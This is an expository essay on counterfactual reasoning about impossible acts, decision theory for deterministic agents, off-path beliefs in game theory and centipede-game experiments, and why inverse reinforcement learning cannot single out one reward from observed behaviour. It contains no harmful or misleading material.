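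A vacuist could reply that the theorems need no counterfactuals. They concern "oracle" machines, imaginary computers with a device attached that answers every question about validity. One can prove that such a machine can work out which programs halt but not which sentences of arithmetic are true. Jenny accepts that these proofs need no counterfactuals but argues that the idea of reducing one problem to another does, and that reinterpreting it would change what the theorists take themselves to be doing. That seems a strong point about how they understand their subject, but it is weaker as a proof that vacuism is false, because the vacuist can keep all the theorems.

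*Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* takes a middle position. It argues that when a counterpossible isn't trivially true, people are reading it epistemically, as a claim about what to conclude from a supposition given what they know. On that reading, a student who doesn't know whether an algorithm for validity exists can sensibly ask what else would follow if one did.

### Kinds of impossibility

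Letting impossible worlds break any rule may give up too much of ordinary logic. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) uses the example "if gold had atomic number 50, gold would still be a metal." Many philosophers hold that gold has atomic number 79 by its nature, so the antecedent is metaphysically impossible. But it doesn't contradict itself, and a chemist who supposes it still uses ordinary logic. A theory with a single category of impossible worlds, where logic may fail, doesn't justify her in doing so.

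Huang and Wen therefore sort worlds into three layers. The innermost layer contains the metaphysically possible worlds. The middle layer contains worlds that obey classical logic but break some metaphysical necessity, such as gold's atomic number. In the outermost layer, logic can fail. A logically possible antecedent leads only to worlds in the two inner layers, so whatever follows logically from the chemist's conclusions also holds. In an extended version of the system, every antecedent must lead to at least one world, so no conditional is true merely because its antecedent leads to no worlds.

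The logic doesn't determine which chemical facts would still hold if the atomic number changed. (The element that really has atomic number 50 is tin, which is also a metal.) The robot example is underdetermined in the same way. A program's output on a given input is a matter of arithmetic. If arithmetic is treated as an addition to logic, a world where the robot's program answers "right" can belong to the middle layer, where logic holds and some fact of arithmetic fails, but the system doesn't determine which fact. If arithmetic is treated as part of logic, that world belongs to the outermost layer, where anything might be true.

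### What could have been different about the robot

"If the robot had turned right" can mean several things, and most of them are possible.

Conditionals about behaviour usually suppose an input that was possible but didn't occur. For example, if the left road had been longer, the robot would have turned right, and anyone can check this by running the program on other lengths. Determinism makes such conditionals easier to establish, because the program fixes an answer for every input.

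The engineer could have installed a different program, such as one that takes the longer road, perhaps to deliver something to the café. Many other programs would also have turned right at this gate but behaved differently elsewhere.

The same program could not have given a different output on the same input. If the agent is a fixed program, every act but one is impossible in this sense, so the value $Q(s,a)$ of each rejected act seems to rest on a counterpossible, here a conditional about outcomes whose antecedent is impossible.

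Soares and Fallenstein raised this problem for decision theory in their 2015 paper *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. They wanted to define exactly which action is best for a deterministic program in a deterministic world. This requires comparing what would happen under each action, even though the program will take only one. Vacuism doesn't allow the comparison. For a program that turns left, it makes "if it turned right, it would do well" and "if it turned right, it would do badly" both true.

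### How a proof search goes wrong

One of the two methods they examine searches for proofs. Call the agent's program $A()$ and the world it acts in $E()$, where $E()$ is itself a program that contains the agent and computes how well things turn out. The search goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome $o$ it tries every action $a$, and looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, of

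$$A() = a \;\rightarrow\; E() = o$$

The procedure recommends the first action for which it finds a proof. Nobody could run this search in general, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists, but Soares and Fallenstein intend it as a definition of "best action" and not as a practical algorithm. Its attraction is that nobody has to specify where in the world the agent is, because any proof about what follows from $A() = a$ takes account of every place where $A()$ matters.

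The arrow is the material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. Suppose an agent can choose High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and its program is a single instruction to output Low. If someone uses the search to find this agent's best action, the right answer is High.

The search begins with the best outcome, 3. Suppose it tries Med before High. The program always outputs Low, so it is easy to prove that it doesn't output Med. By the principle of explosion, it follows that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3. The search finds this proof and recommends Med. The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the outcome Med would produce. It would also work for an outcome of a million, if that were on the list. Researchers call proofs like this spurious.

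The error disappears in one case, when the agent's program is the proof search itself, applied to its own code and its own world. Suppose the axioms prove that this agent won't take some action $a$. Then they also prove that taking $a$ leads to the best outcome, and the search will find such a proof while it is still checking the best outcome. If the agent then chose $a$, the axioms would have proved something false. So, provided the axioms prove no falsehoods, the agent must choose another action that also provably leads to the best outcome. Because it takes that action, the "if" part is true and the best outcome follows. If instead the axioms don't rule out any of the agent's actions, no "if" part is provably false, so the search can't build a spurious proof from one.

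This protects an agent reasoning about itself, but not an observer. Like someone asking about the program that always outputs Low, he is analysing a program other than his own reasoning, and the better he understands it, the more actions he can prove it won't take. If he defined the value of each rejected act by what he could prove from assuming the agent took it, perfect knowledge of the agent would leave him unable to say what any of those acts was worth.

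### Ways to suppose a different act

The alternatives to proof search differ in what they change to model the agent acting otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein compare two of them using a Prisoner's Dilemma between players who run the same deterministic program and know that they do. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

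Pearl's method changes the physical act. It sets the first player's move to "defect" and leaves everything that the move doesn't cause unchanged, including the copy's move. If the copy cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting $2p + 1$, so defecting is better by 1 whatever $p$ is. This is the standard advice of causal decision theory, which many decision theorists, including Lewis, accept. The supposed act would be possible if a hardware fault changed the player's move after the program produced its output. The main objection is that the calculation gives weight to outcomes in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, although both players know that identical programs can't produce different outputs. Soares and Fallenstein therefore think the method fails to find the best action.

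Soares and Fallenstein prefer to change the output of the algorithm, an approach that Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed independently. If the program outputs "cooperate," both players cooperate and each gets 2. If it outputs "defect," each gets 1. So a selfish player should cooperate. But nobody knows how to do this in general. A general method would have to recognise the same algorithm when it is written in another language or deliberately disguised. It would also have to determine how changing one algorithm's output affects others that resemble it, or that base their choices on a rough model of it. In a causal model, equations specify how a change spreads. Soares and Fallenstein found no equivalent for changes to logical facts, and they acknowledge that no satisfactory general method may exist.

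A third approach gives up the impossible supposition and lets the source code depend on the policy. If the robot had turned right, its program would have been different, and anyone who inspected the code would have found that different program, so there is no contradiction. The difficulty is choosing the other program. Suppose the robot has learned over many trips that the left road is worth 10 and the right road 5. A program that turns right after that experience may be most likely in a world where the right road is worth 100. The value of turning right would then reflect that world rather than ours. We could choose the smallest change, a program identical to the robot's except for its answer at this gate. That usually gives sensible results, but somebody must have written the altered program. As with Ana's letter, we face the problem of backtracking, because we still have to decide how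 much of the program's history to change.

The remaining approach relies on the agent's ignorance. An agent that hasn't finished its calculation doesn't yet know what it will output, so as far as it can tell each act is still possible, and it can estimate what is likely to happen given that it takes each one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, so it cooperates with its copy. It can learn from experience that similar agents behave alike, so it doesn't need to read the other player's code. The agents might be similar because they share a base model or because they reached similar solutions separately.

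But this uncertainty disappears once the agent has worked out that it will cooperate. Defecting then has probability zero, and the probability of anything given that it defects is undefined. An observer who has already run the program has this problem from the start. Treating acts as evidence can also lead to the mistake Ana would make if she took the long road at 8:45 and expected to be on time.

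### What cooperating with a copy shows about values

What an observer infers from seeing a player cooperate with its exact copy depends on which of these approaches he thinks the player is using. The payoffs below are Soares and Fallenstein's, but the calculation about the observer is ours.

Suppose the player knows that it faces a copy, always takes the act it considers best, and values its own payoff plus $w$ times the copy's. A selfish player has $w = 0$, and a player with $w = 1$ cares about both payoffs equally. The observer wants to find $w$.

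If the copy's act stays fixed, there are two cases. When the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth $2 + 2w$ and defecting is worth 3. When the copy defects, cooperating is worth $3w$ and defecting is worth $1 + w$. In both cases cooperating is at least as good exactly when

$$w \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So the observer concludes that the player weights the copy's payoff at least half as much as its own, whatever the player expected the copy to do.

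If the two players' acts always match, cooperating is worth $2 + 2w$ and defecting is worth $1 + w$. A purely selfish player ($w = 0$) cooperates, because 2 is more than 1. So does a mildly spiteful one, since cooperating is better for every $w$ above −1. Observing cooperation therefore tells us almost nothing about $w$, although it had seemed to show considerable concern for the other player.

Defection has the opposite effect. If the player treats the copy's act as fixed, its defection is consistent with any $w$ up to ½, so it could be selfish or even moderately kind. If it treats the two acts as moving together, defection implies a $w$ of −1 or less, meaning that it would give up a unit of its own payoff to reduce the copy's by a unit. An observer who wrongly assumed that the player saw the acts as linked would mistake ordinary selfishness for malice.

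The two readings are the ends of a range. Soares and Fallenstein also discuss an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the acts match with probability $q$, whichever act the player chooses, then cooperating is optimal when

$$w \ge \frac{3 - 4q}{3 - 2q}$$

| Chance that the acts match | Lowest $w$ at which cooperating is optimal |
|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 0.5 |
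| 75% | 0 |
| 80% | −0.14 |
| 90% | −0.5 |
| 100% (exact copy) | −1 |

A selfish player that regards its own act as making a match likely should therefore cooperate once the chance of a match reaches three in four. A player that treats the opponent's act as fixed still needs a $w$ of at least ½ to cooperate, however often the acts match.

The player acted on its own view of what would follow from each act, so the observer has to use that view even if he thinks it is mistaken. Deciding which reading is correct decision theory therefore doesn't help him. He could learn more by pairing the player with an opponent that tosses a coin, since both readings then require a $w$ of at least ½ for cooperation. If the player cooperates with its copy but defects against the coin, and its values haven't changed, the observer has good evidence that it treats its own act and the copy's as linked.

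### When the observer can ignore the impossibility

None of this affects the conclusion at Ana's gate, because nothing else on either road depends on what the robot's program outputs. Whether we imagine a steering fault, a different output or a program altered at a single point, the robot takes the long road and arrives ten minutes later. The engineer can replace her impossible antecedent with a possible one, such as "if a fault had sent the robot right," and reach the same conclusion. She can do this without settling the argument between Williamson and his critics, as long as she doesn't deduce the consequences of a right turn from a description of the program that rules it out.

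This covers most cases in which an observer infers values from the behaviour of a person or machine acting alone. It stops working when something else in the situation runs the same program as the agent being observed, closely resembles that agent or predicts what it will do. The predictor can be imperfect, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example of an artificial agent whose programmers can tell with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

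Suppose that twenty delivery robots running the same program leave the gate together, and that each extra robot on a road adds a minute to everyone's journey. All twenty turn left and take 29 minutes. If one robot alone had turned right, it would have had the right-hand road, which is longer, to itself and arrived in 20 minutes. An observer who imagines this will conclude that the robot wastes nine minutes every day and can't care much about speed. But if the program had answered "right," all twenty would have taken the longer road and needed 39 minutes. An observer who imagines that instead will conclude that turning left saves ten minutes, and will take the same behaviour as a sign that the robot wants speed.

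## What a very unlikely act would show

On the 251st morning, Ana turns right. Her neighbour has assumed that she wants to get to work quickly and chooses by the Boltzmann rule, so his model gave this turn a small but nonzero probability. He can call it a slip and keep his view of what she wants, or conclude that she wanted something on the long road this morning.

He can answer this with Bayes' rule once he supplies the numbers. Suppose he counts the ten minutes that Ana saves by turning left as one unit of value and sets the rationality parameter $\beta$ at 5 (0.5 per minute). If she wants speed, the chance that she turns right is then about 0.67%, or one morning in 150, as before.

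Suppose the neighbour had also allowed a 1% chance that she would have an unusual reason to go right, such as a letter to post, and that such a reason makes a right turn 99% likely. Now that she has turned right, the chance that she had one is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.99 \times 0.0067} \approx 60\%$$

The same right turn makes an unusual reason more than 99% likely when $\beta = 10$, but only 17% likely when $\beta = 3$.

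So the verdict depends on how often Ana slips, and the neighbour has never seen her slip. The year of left turns he watched favours $\beta = 10$ over $\beta = 5$ by only about five to one, and if $\beta = 10$, he would have to watch for 88 years, on average, to see one slip.

His 1% for unusual reasons has no better basis. From 250 left turns in a row, he can conclude that Ana probably turns right on fewer than about 1.2% of mornings, but he can't tell how much of that rate comes from slips and how much from letters. His record is consistent with letters being ten times as common as slips, in which case a right turn means a letter about 91% of the time, and with slips being ten times as common as letters, in which case it means a letter about 9% of the time.

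He would learn more by watching what Ana does next. Someone who has slipped may turn back when she notices, and someone with a letter to post will stop at the postbox. A second right turn the next day would also help. If the unusual reason lasts and slips on different days are independent, that reason is more than 99% likely after two right turns, even with $\beta = 5$. Slips caused by a systematic bias would not be independent.

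### When the model gives the act no chance at all

Now suppose the neighbour assumes that Ana always takes the best act, and that every motive he has considered favours the left turn. The right turn then has probability zero, so conditioning on it is undefined, as it was for the player certain to cooperate with its copy. If he had given even a tiny probability to a motive that favours the right turn, conditioning on that turn would move all his belief to that motive.

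He could discard the model, but game theorists can't do that so easily, because a player's reason for avoiding a move is often what the others would do if she made it. They need to say what would happen after moves that, according to their theory, nobody makes.

In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed treating such moves as small mistakes. Suppose each player has a tiny chance of making any available move at every decision, as if their hand trembled. Every position in the game then has some chance of being reached, so there is always a best reply. Selten looked for equilibria of this trembling game, meaning sets of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own, and then let the trembles shrink towards zero. An equilibrium of the original game is "trembling-hand perfect" if it is a limit of these equilibria.

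David Kreps and Robert Wilson made the players' beliefs explicit in 1982. Their sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and, for every point where someone has to move, a belief about how play got there. Each strategy must be the best one from each of those points on, given the beliefs. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are the limit of what Bayes' rule would give if every move had a small positive probability and the probabilities of the unexpected moves shrank to zero.

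The limit depends on how the mistakes shrink. Suppose the neighbour thinks it equally likely that Ana is in a mild hurry, so that turning left is better by 1, or in a serious hurry, so that it is better by 2. A perfectly rational Ana turns left in both cases. If she slips with probability $\varepsilon$ in both, a right turn leaves him at fifty-fifty however small $\varepsilon$ gets. If a serious hurry cuts the chance of a slip to $\varepsilon^2$, the probability that her hurry is mild becomes

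$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

which approaches certainty as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The Boltzmann rule works in this second way, because it makes costly mistakes much rarer than cheap ones. With $\beta = 5$ it already gives 99.3% for the mild hurry. Kreps and Wilson's condition allows both answers and everything between them, so the neighbour still has to bring his own theory of mistakes.

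In forward induction, a rival approach, an observer assumes the unexpected move was deliberate and works out what the player could have been hoping for. Suppose Ana can eat at her desk, which is worth 2 to her, or join a colleague for lunch at one of two restaurants. They can't talk beforehand. If both go to Ana's favourite, she gets 3 and the colleague gets 1. If both go to the colleague's favourite, those payoffs are reversed. If they go to different restaurants, both get nothing. Both expect that if Ana went out they would end up at the colleague's favourite, so she stays at her desk.

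The colleague hears that Ana has gone out. If she did so by mistake, the colleague has no reason to change the plan and should go to the restaurant they had both expected. This response is part of a sequential equilibrium. Under forward induction, however, the colleague should go to Ana's favourite, because she gave up a guaranteed payoff of 2, which makes sense only if she is aiming for the 3. If the colleague misinterprets why Ana went out, they will go to different restaurants.

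Forward induction works well here because only one purpose would justify going out. It gives less guidance when several purposes would justify the move, or when none would. In both approaches, the observer chooses an interpretation that they can't confirm from the move alone.

### The centipede game

The standard test case for this problem is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns to stop the game or pass. Each pass increases the total payoff, but if one player passes and the other then stops, the first gets less than they would have by stopping. The payoffs below are from the version that chess players played in *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009), where White moves first.

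| Move | Who decides | White's payoff if the game stops here | Black's payoff if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Black | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | White | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Black | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | White | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Black | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end, assuming that both players are rational and care only about their own money:

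1. At move 6, Black gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so he stops.
2. At move 5, White expects that. She gets $64 by stopping and $32 by passing, so she stops.
3. At move 4, Black expects that, and prefers $32 to $16.
4. At move 3, White prefers $16 to $8.
5. At move 2, Black prefers $8 to $4.
6. At move 1, White prefers $4 to $2, so she stops immediately.

The players end up with $5 between them in a game that could have paid $320.

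The trouble starts at move 2, where Black stops because he expects White to be rational at move 3. But Black only gets to decide at move 2 if White has passed, and according to the argument no rational White ever passes. Black must therefore expect rational play from someone who has just done what a rational player wouldn't do.

How much does he have to doubt her before he should pass? If White passes again with probability $p$, Black can stop at move 4 and collect $32. If she stops, he gets $4. So passing is better than taking $8 when

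$$4(1-p) + 32p > 8$$

that is, when $p$ is above one in seven. White's position at move 1 is the same on a smaller scale: if she thinks Black will pass with a probability above one in seven, she should pass and plan to stop at move 3. A selfish, rational White might therefore pass precisely because Black won't know what to make of it.

Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argues that a rational player stays on the expected path because of what she thinks would happen if she left it. Leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when planning their replies. He concludes that any adequate model of a player has to include irrational as well as rational behaviour. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a related argument in 1989 about a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times. They argued that players may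 start with a common belief in each other's rationality, but can't assume that this belief would survive whatever they did.

Robert Aumann defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) by proving that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, play follows the backward-induction path. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The theorem requires each player to be rational at every point in the game, including points the player knows nobody will reach, so it relies on counterfactuals.

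In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) removed that requirement for the centipede. He assumed only that, at the start of play, it is common knowledge that players will choose rationally at the moves that actually arise. A choice counts as rational if the player doesn't know of another that would have paid more. Suppose the latest move that could arise under this assumption is move 3. Then in some case that fits the assumption, Black passes at move 2 although he knows that White will stop at move 3 and leave him with $4, when he could have had $8 by stopping at move 2. So he wasn't rational at a move that did arise, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning shows that no other move after move 1 can be the latest, so White must stop at move 1.

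This proof doesn't depend on what a player would do after an impossible pass. It works from the move before, where someone should already have stopped. Aumann acknowledges that the players still have to consider what might happen at moves nobody reaches, and that the weaker assumption isn't enough in every game.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't answer Binmore's complaint about the 1995 theorem. He accepts that such conclusions follow from their premises. He objects that they establish that White will stop without specifying what she believes would happen if she passed, even though stopping is a good choice only if passing would turn out worse. I think Binmore is right that a theory of good choice needs to specify this belief. Aumann has shown that a pass can't occur alongside this much common knowledge. If a pass occurs anyway, Black learns that some part of the assumption was false, but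 not which part.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose nearest-world account of conditionals came up earlier, concluded that common knowledge of rationality doesn't guarantee the backward-induction outcome, contrary to Aumann's 1995 theorem. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces the disagreement to how each reads "if the player were to reach this point, the player would be rational there", and gives a model in which both results hold under suitable assumptions. In practice, the question is whether Black, when he imagines that White has passed, keeps his earlier opinion of what she would do next or lets the pass change it.

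White's reason for passing matters to Black only because it helps him predict what she will do at move 3. If her hand slipped, as in Selten's account, the slip is no evidence about her next move, so she will still stop at move 3 and Black should stop now. If she passed hoping that he would pass too, she also plans to stop at move 3, so he should stop and take the $8. But if she likes to see both players do well, or doesn't think that far ahead, she may pass again, and Black should pass if the chance of that is better than one in seven.

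### What players do

McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992) reports the first well-known laboratory test of the game. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), in Engineering & Science, describes the design. The subjects were 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College, who played for cash over a computer network. In the basic version, the two pots started at 40 and 10 cents, each pass doubled both, and the game ended after at most four moves. Subjects met each opponent only once, so nobody could exploit what they had learned about an opponent. Other sessions used six moves or higher stakes.

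The first player stopped immediately in 7% of the four-move games, 1% of the six-move games and 15% of the high-stakes games, according to EconPort, an online library for teaching economics. Only one of the 138 subjects took the money at every opportunity, and nine never took it. Subjects stopped sooner in later games, so some seem to have been learning.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results by assuming a small chance that a player's opponent is an altruist. Even a selfish player then has a reason to pass early, because the opponent may be an altruist and pass back, or may mistake the player for one and pass in the hope of a larger pot. Their model, which also included random errors, fitted the data well.

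They and Mark Fey then tested it in a version of the game where the total stayed the same. The two pots started out equal, and each pass moved a quarter of one pot into the other. Altruists could not make the pair better off by passing, and anyone who cared about fairness should have stopped immediately. More than half the games still went beyond the first move, but they ended early. The three researchers replaced the altruism explanation with quantal response, a theory in which everyone makes mistakes, costlier mistakes are rarer, and everyone knows this about everyone else. The theory fitted both experiments. In its usual form, it is the Boltzmann rule applied to players who expect each other to follow it.

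That doesn't settle whether error explains why people pass. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) reviewed the experiments and judged concern for others the most powerful explanation. *Quantal response* can account for the passing in the constant-sum game, but that doesn't show that altruism plays no part when the pot grows.

For *Field centipedes* (2009), Palacios-Huerta and Volij went to chess tournaments, where players are used to reasoning several moves ahead, and had 211 pairs play the centipede once for the payoffs in the table above. Of these pairs, 69% stopped at the first move. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (Causal Methods, 2020) gives the results by rank. All 26 grandmasters who moved first stopped immediately, as did 22 of 29 players with the next-highest title, International Master. Among students who played once, 7.5% stopped at the first move.

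They also ran a laboratory experiment with ten repetitions. Chess players facing each other soon settled on stopping immediately, while students facing each other didn't. Immediate stopping was ten times as common when students faced chess players as when they faced other students, according to the abstract of the working paper, *Field Centipedes*. This comparison helps separate explanations because it changes the opponent but not the kind of subject. A different opponent can change a student's expectations without changing her ability to reason backwards. It might also change her goodwill, if she feels less of it towards a chess player than towards another student.

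Levitt and colleagues repeated the field experiment at two American tournaments in 2008 and got almost the opposite result. Four of the 102 first movers stopped immediately, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did. The researchers had followed the earlier design closely, and they offer only a tentative explanation, which is that tournament chess players often make cooperative deals such as agreed draws. One grandmaster said he would have stopped against an enemy but could trust a friend.

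They also checked whether the players could reason backwards. In "race to 100", two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. Another version allowed numbers up to 10. Since one player wins and the other gets nothing, kindness and guesses about the opponent hardly matter. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them moved first in the centipede, and none stopped at the first move. An inability to see the backward-induction argument can't explain why they passed.

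Passing was not necessarily generous either. White players who passed at move 1 ended up with $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have had by stopping. Reading those passes as altruism would be the same kind of mistake as misreading Ana's left turns without knowing what she expected on the other road.

Move 6 is easier to interpret, because Black's expectations no longer matter. By passing, he gives up $64 for certain and White gains $224. Seven of the 19 players who got that far passed. A Boltzmann rule can estimate how likely they were to do so by mistake. Levitt and colleagues didn't fit one, but their figures allow a rough attempt. If value is proportional to dollars, White players judged the average gain from passing correctly, and everyone has the same $\beta$, then four stops in 102 at move 1 imply a $\beta$ of about 0.078 per dollar. At move 6, that gives Black about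 a 0.7% chance of passing by mistake, so seven passes out of 19 would be strong evidence that the players who passed wanted something besides money.

Suppose instead that each doubling of the money adds the same amount of value. The same calculation then gives a 21% chance of a mistaken pass at move 6, or about four in 19. Seven passes are no longer remarkable in such a small group. Whether the passes look like kindness or carelessness depends on how the observer measures the loss from a mistake, which is one of the things he was trying to infer.

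None of these experiments settles the disagreement between Aumann and Binmore. Aumann's theorem applies only when rationality is common knowledge, and nobody established that among students or at a chess tournament, so frequent passing doesn't refute him. In the American experiments, passing paid better than stopping. This supports a weaker point, which Levitt and colleagues attribute to Philip Reny, that passing at the first move can be perfectly rational. All 26 of the Spanish grandmasters stopped, as backward induction predicts, so none of their opponents had to decide what a grandmaster's pass meant.

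## Reward functions that fit the same observed behaviour

A player's moves in the centipede game are hard to interpret because they depend on what she expects her opponent to do. Inferring values should be easier when an agent acts alone, always takes the best action, and knows where every action leads. But even if the observer knows all this and has watched long enough to learn the agent's whole policy, many reward functions fit what he knows, and some of them lead to opposite predictions once the environment changes.

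### The act taken and the acts not taken

An act is optimal when no other act has a higher value. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell turned this definition into a test for candidate reward functions. They let the reward depend only on the state, so being at the office can have a reward but the act of walking there can't. Write $\pi(s)$ for the act the agent takes in state $s$, and $V^\pi(s')$ for the total discounted reward it can expect from $s'$ onwards if it keeps to its policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and every other act $a$,

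$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, gives a short derivation. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels when comparing the values of two actions. The discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies the future value of both actions, so it cancels too.

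$V^\pi$ also depends on the reward, so Ng and Russell rewrote the condition with the reward as the only unknown. Call the agent's chosen act $a_1$ in every state. Put the rewards of all the states into a list $R$, and put the transition probabilities for each act into a matrix, $P_{a_1}$ for the chosen act and $P_a$ for another. With $I$ as the identity matrix, the condition becomes

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\succeq\; 0$$

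where $\succeq 0$ means that no entry is negative. The second bracket, once inverted, turns rewards into values by adding up the discounted visits that the agent will make to each state. The first compares where the two acts lead. Because every condition is linear in $R$, a computer can search for a suitable reward efficiently with a standard method called linear programming, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

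Each inequality compares the act the agent took with one it didn't take. For a given reward, the observer can estimate the left-hand side by watching what happens after the agent acts. The right-hand side concerns an act the agent never takes in that state, so he has no data on it. To estimate it, he needs to know what would happen if the agent took that act and, if the act leads somewhere the agent never goes, what the agent would do there. In Ana's case, he has to know that the long road passes the café and what she would do on reaching it. Here he knows both only because we have assumed that he knows the environment and the whole policy.

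Even with all of this supplied, a reward of zero everywhere passes the test, because every value is then zero and each inequality becomes $0 \ge 0$. An agent with this reward doesn't care what happens, so any behaviour is optimal for it. Martin notes in another set of slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that any constant reward has the same effect, and that multiplying a reward by five leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Ng and Russell used the term "degeneracy" for the existence of many rewards that fit the same behaviour, and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms.

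They dealt with it by preferring rewards that make the chosen act much better than the next best, with a cap on the size of any reward. They also preferred small rewards that are zero in most states. The Gradient calls these heuristics intuitive, but they can lead to odd conclusions. Suppose that the short road takes Ana to the office and the long road takes her to the café, and that rewards must lie between −10 and 10. The gap between the two roads is largest when the office has a reward of 10 and the café −10, so the neighbour would conclude that Ana hates a place where he has never seen her. In this example, a weak penalty on large rewards doesn't change that answer, and a strong enough one shrinks both rewards to zero.

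The Boltzmann rule excludes the zero reward, because an indifferent agent would choose at random and would almost never turn left 250 times in a row. Under this rule, choice frequencies also depend on the size of the gap in value between two acts, not just its sign, so exact frequencies might seem enough to identify the reward.

### One set of choices, two rewards

They don't, as a simplified version of Ana's roads shows. From home, the short road leads to the office and the long road to the café, and the trip ends at whichever she reaches. She arrives one step after she sets out, and the discount factor is 0.9.

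Under the *destination reward*, being at the office is worth 10, being at the café is worth 4, and neither road has a reward of its own. The two acts at home are then worth

$$Q(\text{short}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9 \qquad Q(\text{long}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$$

Under the *road reward*, Ana doesn't care which of the two places she ends up in, but she dislikes the long road, perhaps because it is steep. Taking it has a reward of −5.4, and everything else has a reward of 0:

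$$Q(\text{short}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0 \qquad Q(\text{long}) = -5.4 + 0.9 \times 0 = -5.4$$

The short road is better by 5.4 either way, and the Boltzmann rule depends only on this gap:

$$P(\text{long}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{5.4\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, Ana takes the long road on 0.45% of mornings under either reward. A neighbour who watched her forever would learn this frequency exactly and still couldn't tell which reward she had.

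Now swap the destinations, so that the short road leads to the café and the long road to the office.

| | Short road, before | Long road, before | Short road, after | Long road, after | Predicted choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination reward | 9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9 | Long road |
| Road reward | 0 | −5.4 | 0 | −5.4 | Short road |

Ana now takes the long road on 99.55% of mornings if she has the destination reward, and the short road equally often if she has the road reward. The neighbour can be almost certain of what she will do under either reward, but his record gives him no reason to think one reward more likely than the other.

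### Potential-based shaping

We can build any number of such rivals. Rawat and Rust give the general formula, which in the notation used here is

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward and $h$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The method is called potential-based reward shaping, and $h$ is the potential. Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping a reward in this way never changes the policy. To turn the destination reward into the road reward, set $h$ to 9 at home, 10 at the office, 4 at the café and 0 once the trip is over:

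- short road: $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$
- long road: $0 + 0.9 \times 4 - 9 = -5.4$
- office: $10 - 10 = 0$
- café: $4 - 4 = 0$

Ana loses $h(s)$ when she leaves a place and gains $h(s')$, discounted, when she reaches the next. Her gain on arriving at the café cancels her loss on leaving it, so over the whole trip she loses only the 9 from leaving home. She loses the same 9 on both roads, so $h$ can't affect which one she prefers.

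After the swap, the shaping terms no longer match the roads' destinations. The −5.4 for the long road combines −9 for leaving home with +3.6 for arriving at the café. Once the long road leads to the office, the arrival term should be +9, but the reward for taking that road still includes only +3.6. The short road has the opposite error. Rawat and Rust state the general result that two rewards related by shaping can produce different behaviour under new transition probabilities.

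The trouble comes from attaching the adjustment to the road. Suppose instead that Ana loses 5.4 whenever she goes from home to the café, by either road, and that all other rewards are 0. This also fits her choices, but after the swap she would lose 5.4 on the short road, so she takes the long one. The 1999 paper defined shaping with an adjustment that depends on where the agent actually arrives, and such an adjustment remains harmless when the roads change. As long as each road has only one destination, the neighbour can't tell whether Ana dislikes the long road or dislikes going to the café.

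Rawat and Rust point out that the observer can get a perfect fit even more simply, by using the logarithm of each act's observed probability as its reward. For Ana, with $\beta = 1$, this gives −0.0045 for the short road and −5.4045 for the long one, which is almost the road reward. The observer has only rewritten her policy in different units, yet the reward passes every test of fit to her behaviour in the old environment. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a reward captures what an agent wants.

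### What singles out one reward

In a world with $S$ states and $A$ acts in each, a reward function consists of $S \times A$ numbers. A policy gives the observer only $S \times (A-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The observer is therefore missing one number per state, which is exactly how many $h$ has. Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one.

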